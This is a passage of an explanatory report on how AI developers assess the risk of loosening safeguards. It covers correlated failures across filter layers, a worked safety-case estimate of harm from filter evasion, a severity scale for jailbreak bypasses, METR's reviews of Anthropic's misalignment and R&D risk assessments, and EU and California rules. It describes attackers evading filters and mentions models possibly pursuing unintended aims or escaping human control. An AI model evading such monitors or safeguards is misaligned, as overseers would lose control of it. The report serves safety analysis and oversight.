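One condition they consider is a sudden jump in AI abilities, which could defeat several methods that had worked on weaker models. Another is that developers may be unwilling to accept the "safety tax", the drawbacks of making a system safe, such as slower or less useful answers. This second condition matters especially when controls are relaxed, because a company under commercial pressure may loosen its training, filters and monitoring in the same year, even if the three have no technical weakness in common.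 Tests that hold the safeguards fixed cannot detect this correlation.

Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many ways of failing are common to several methods, though with notable variation. They recommend prioritising methods that fail under different conditions, sometimes even over methods that fail less often. Their analysis rests on reasoned judgement, not measurement, so it can suggest which combinations to test but can't provide a correlation for the formula. Yang's comparison of the rules with a fourth judge gives their recommendation some experimental support.

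### What developers disclose about joint failures

According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, security researchers routinely recommend layered safeguards without measuring whether the layers fail on different inputs. Yang looked at several published designs for controlling agents and found no measurement of how one check's errors relate to another's. Both statements are about research papers, but companies may have measured more on their own systems.

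Anthropic has published results for single layers, such as the miss rate under attack of the predecessors to its biology classifiers, and for whole systems, such as outside testers' attempts to get working exploits from Fable 5.1. A whole-system test better measures how safe a product currently is. But if no attack succeeds, the developer can't tell whether one layer stopped them all or several layers could each have done so alone. The developer needs to know this before loosening any layer.

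The auto mode study is an exception, because readers can calculate the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's from its published counts. The correlation was only about 0.09, but the testers missed so much that they were still a poor backup.

For any two layers, a developer could publish how many harmful requests both caught, only the first caught, only the second caught and neither caught. Outsiders could then calculate the correlation between the layers' failures and the effect of removing either layer. Publishing these counts would not reveal the test questions, so it would help attackers much less than publishing the tests. The developer would also need to state which kinds of attack the tests included and whether referrals to a person counted as catches.

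Counts like these can't show whether layers fail independently when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when software has to be almost perfectly reliable. For example, two independent layers that each miss one harmful request in a thousand would jointly miss one in a million. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a developer would have to run about three million harmful test requests without a joint miss. After 560 requests with no joint misses, a better result than any of Yang's pairs achieved, the developer could rule out only a joint miss rate above about 0.5%.

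## How the remaining risk is estimated before and after a change

A joint miss rate measures how often harmful requests get past every layer, but not how much harm follows. To estimate that, a developer also needs to know how many people try to misuse the model, how long they persist and how much the model helps them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to combine these inputs. It describes its calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", so its totals are also highly uncertain, but the calculation helps show what changes when a filter is loosened.

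### What a safety case has to show

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for AI. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could do serious harm and argues that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

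Clymer and colleagues wrote a control case for an imaginary developer, who wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm. The developer makes three main claims:

- Only one route to harm matters.
- The risk from that route stays below the limit as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures.
- The safeguards will stay in place or improve.

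Relaxing the safeguards contradicts the third claim. The developer then has to support the second claim again for the new set of safeguards, because the old evidence was about the system before the change.

### From testers' effort to expected harm

The developer first measures how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and hired testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The testers should be more skilled than the expected attackers, have at least the same resources and earn large sums for succeeding. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve that shows requests fulfilled against time spent.

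Time is more informative than a miss rate here, because it reflects how quickly attackers can retry.

The developer simulates account bans, since a tester who kept losing accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

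The developer then estimates the harm per year:

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average harm from a successful one. The chance of success after spending time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average attacker's chance of success. The developer calculates expected harm for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds, which the researchers call uplift.

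The testers' results enter through p(t). Experts estimate how quickly an attacker would progress with an unprotected model, and the developer delays that progress by the time spent on evasion:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day with the unprotected model, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose 30 days of unrestricted help, or 30Q requests, would give someone a 2% chance of success. If getting the same help past the safeguards takes another 90 days, then E(30Q) is 90 days and that person reaches a 2% chance after 120 days.

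The calculation assumes a fixed number of independent attempts by people who make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but say a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. They also consider only people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The estimate would therefore leave out the well-funded groups that led Anthropic to add its broad biology filter.

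### A loosened filter, worked through

In this invented example, ten people a year try to cause a disaster that would do $100 million of damage. Eight give up after 40 days and two after 120. With a strict filter, getting each day's worth of help from the model takes three extra days of evading the filter, so 120 days of effort yield 30 days' worth of help. A looser filter cuts the three extra days to one, so the same effort yields 60 days' worth.

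| | No AI assistant | Strict filter | Looser filter | No safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of evasion per day's worth of help | | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of success after 40 days | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of success after 120 days | 1% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Expected damage per year | $2.8 million | $5.6 million | $20 million | $48 million |
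| Damage added by the assistant | | $2.8 million | $17.2 million | $45.2 million |

Loosening the filter cuts the time it takes to evade it by two thirds but multiplies the added damage by about six, because in this example the chance of success grows faster than the amount of help. If the developer's limit is $10 million of added damage a year, only the strict filter meets it.

The number of attempts and the damage from each success are among the hardest inputs to estimate, but the sixfold increase doesn't depend on them as long as they stay the same when the filter changes. A developer can therefore compare two settings more confidently than it can estimate the total risk under either, though it needs the total to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

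### Which inputs to measure again

The developer has to measure the evasion time again on the whole system, because other safeguards may depend on the filter. In the system Clymer and colleagues describe, repeated suspicious requests lead to a ban, and the developer retrains the model and classifiers every day on newly discovered bypasses, including those the output classifier identifies. A looser filter flags fewer requests, so bans come later and the retraining has fewer examples. The time penalty for bans could therefore fall even if the ban rules stay the same.

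If the developer has changed the definition of what is forbidden, the test requests need to change too. They should include newly permitted requests that could contribute to an attack, or the test will miss the risk that the new rule adds.

The number of attackers and their persistence also need to be estimated again. A looser filter could attract people who would not have tried before. If five more people a year tried, with the same distribution of persistence as the existing attackers, the added damage in the example would rise from $17.2 million to about $27 million.

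Records of blocked attempts can help estimate this number. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. But a looser filter detects fewer attempts, so a fall in detections after a relaxation wouldn't show that there were fewer attempts.

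The developer can only reuse the estimate of what the unprotected model can do if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity filter on the day it released Fable 5.1, so both the model and the filter needed new measurements. The estimate of what attackers can do without AI doesn't depend on the filter, but it still goes out of date as other tools improve.

### Updating the estimate after release

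Far more people try to defeat a product's safeguards after release than before, and they share what they find. The imaginary developer therefore keeps paying testers to try to defeat them. The testers may spend months on this, search social media and buy bypasses on black markets. If the updated risk estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

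To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a simple method that unlocks everything the model can do. In the simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer with a looser filter starts closer to the limit and would probably have less time.

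The researchers chose the month arbitrarily, and they leave open what to do about harms that take only a few days or a few requests. Their method therefore seems better suited to biological weapons, which may take months to make, than to some cyberattacks. Very cautious estimates are only a partial solution, because the researchers warn that evaluations can end up "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

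### A severity scale for bypasses

A developer who learns of a new bypass needs to decide quickly how urgent it is. In June 2026, after the dispute over Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's filter, Anthropic proposed a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each bypass on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The bypass significantly speeds up even experts |
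| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many different attack tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

The scale can rank bypasses when one scores higher on every criterion. It is less helpful for comparing a broad bypass that few people could find with a narrow one that anyone can copy from a website, because the June proposal doesn't specify how to weight the criteria. For the most severe class, such as a bypass that someone is already using to devastate power grids, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity.

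The scores don't yield a probability of harm. Capability gain resembles the difference between an attacker's chances with and without the model, and ease and discoverability resemble the time spent on evasion. But the scale doesn't account for the number of attackers, their persistence or the damage they would do. It also covers only known bypasses, so a newly loosened filter could have none on record just because nobody has attacked it yet. And someone who makes a newly permitted request hasn't bypassed anything, so the scale doesn't measure the risk of the relaxation itself.

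### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's published assessment of one major risk, misalignment, relies more on verbal judgements than on a calculation like Clymer and colleagues'. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The section on it in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the argument into eight claims, for example that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by ai.rud.is, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

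Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

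Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters because companies often rely on monitoring when they loosen another control.

The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but this came too late for the October review.

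Better access doesn't remove the difficulty of measuring the risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an outside auditor can verify little cleanly.

### When a capability argument expires

If a risk is low mainly because models can't do something, that reason no longer holds once they can. METR's reviews of another risk show how quickly this can happen. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. It relied on evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such work in key fields, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

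Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the risk as low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The same thing can happen to a relaxation. Suppose the developer in the worked example releases a model that helps attackers twice as fast, without changing its filter. With the strict filter, the added damage rises from $2.8 million to $17.2 million, the same as for the old model with the looser filter. With the looser filter, it rises to $45.2 million, the same as for the old model with no safeguards. A safe filter setting could therefore become unsafe within months, even if nobody changes it.

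Anthropic permits searches of source code for vulnerabilities partly because its newest model was no better at the task than one already on sale. That reason no longer applies if the next model is much better. A developer who loosens a control for this reason should record which test result supported the decision and what score would end the looser setting. Otherwise, the staff who release the next model may treat that setting as normal.

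### Four ways to check a change

**Running the new filter silently** means the old filter keeps making the decisions while the developer records what the new one would have done. Staff can then read only the requests on which the two disagree. In the earlier invented example of a chatbot with a million requests a day, the new filter would newly allow about 8,500 harmless requests and 0.4 harmful ones a day. Staff who read 1,000 of these a day would find a harmful one about every three weeks, whereas finding one by reading random traffic would take years.

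Attackers never see the new filter's decisions during a silent run, so the run can't show how well the filter withstands attackers who react to them. Anthropic's account of its stricter Fable 5 classifier in June doesn't describe a silent run. The auto mode study used a similar method, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands, though in a test environment.

**Comparison on past traffic** gives a similar result without the wait. Anthropic did this with its cybersecurity filters in September 2026, though only to measure false positives. The method needs stored conversations, so it can't cover customers whose data the company doesn't keep. Old traffic may also contain few of the requests that users had learned would fail.

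**Staged release** gives the looser control to a few users first. Anthropic introduced auto mode this way, first as an option and later as the default. The early stages limit the damage from a mistake but provide little evidence about rare harms. If the invented chatbot's developer gave the looser filter to 1% of users, false positives in that group would fall from about 100 a day to 15, an obvious improvement within a day. But the filter would miss a harmful request from that group only about once every 200 days.

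With **a threshold for reversal**, the developer commits in advance to restoring the control if a measurement gets bad enough. Auto mode has one for single sessions: Claude Code goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. Actions that the classifier misses don't count toward this threshold, and Anthropic published no miss rate at which it would withdraw auto mode altogether.

Because harmful requests are rare, a threshold based on testers' effort would give an earlier warning than one based on incidents. In the worked example, the added damage reaches the $10 million limit when evasion takes about 1.6 days for each day's worth of help. The developer could restore the strict filter as soon as any tester gets below two days, which would leave some room for error.

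### What the law requires when safeguards weaken

The EU's code of practice and California's main law on advanced AI mainly cover the framework, the document where a developer explains how it manages its most serious risks. Neither forbids developers from loosening safeguards.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate. The code gives the example of safeguards that "have become or are likely to become materially less effective", which could easily describe a large relaxation. A company that updates its framework must record how and why, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update.

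The code also supports careful relaxations. It treats a company's discovery of more precise methods as progress, for example ones that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Signing is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since August 2026.

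California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) legally requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

A developer may be able to loosen a filter without changing its framework, and then the 30-day rule doesn't apply. A developer must also publish a risk summary when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, but each developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. A separate filter isn't part of the model, so a developer could argue that changing one doesn't modify the model.

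The law is also limited to catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Changes to rules on erotica or political opinions would normally fall outside it. The definition includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Help for a human hacker, which Anthropic's cybersecurity filters are largely meant to prevent, therefore seems mostly outside the definition.

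SB 53 is stricter than Anthropic's severity scale in one respect. It excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source isn't another large AI model, so a developer can't use this exception just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

Mowshowitz relays criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that the company wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework". Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. If only the second document counts as the framework under SB 53, Anthropic could weaken the first without triggering the 30-day rule.

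Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This applies whether or not the framework has changed. A company could therefore break the law by assuring the public that a loosened biology filter still worked when its own tests showed otherwise, even if it was free to loosen the filter.
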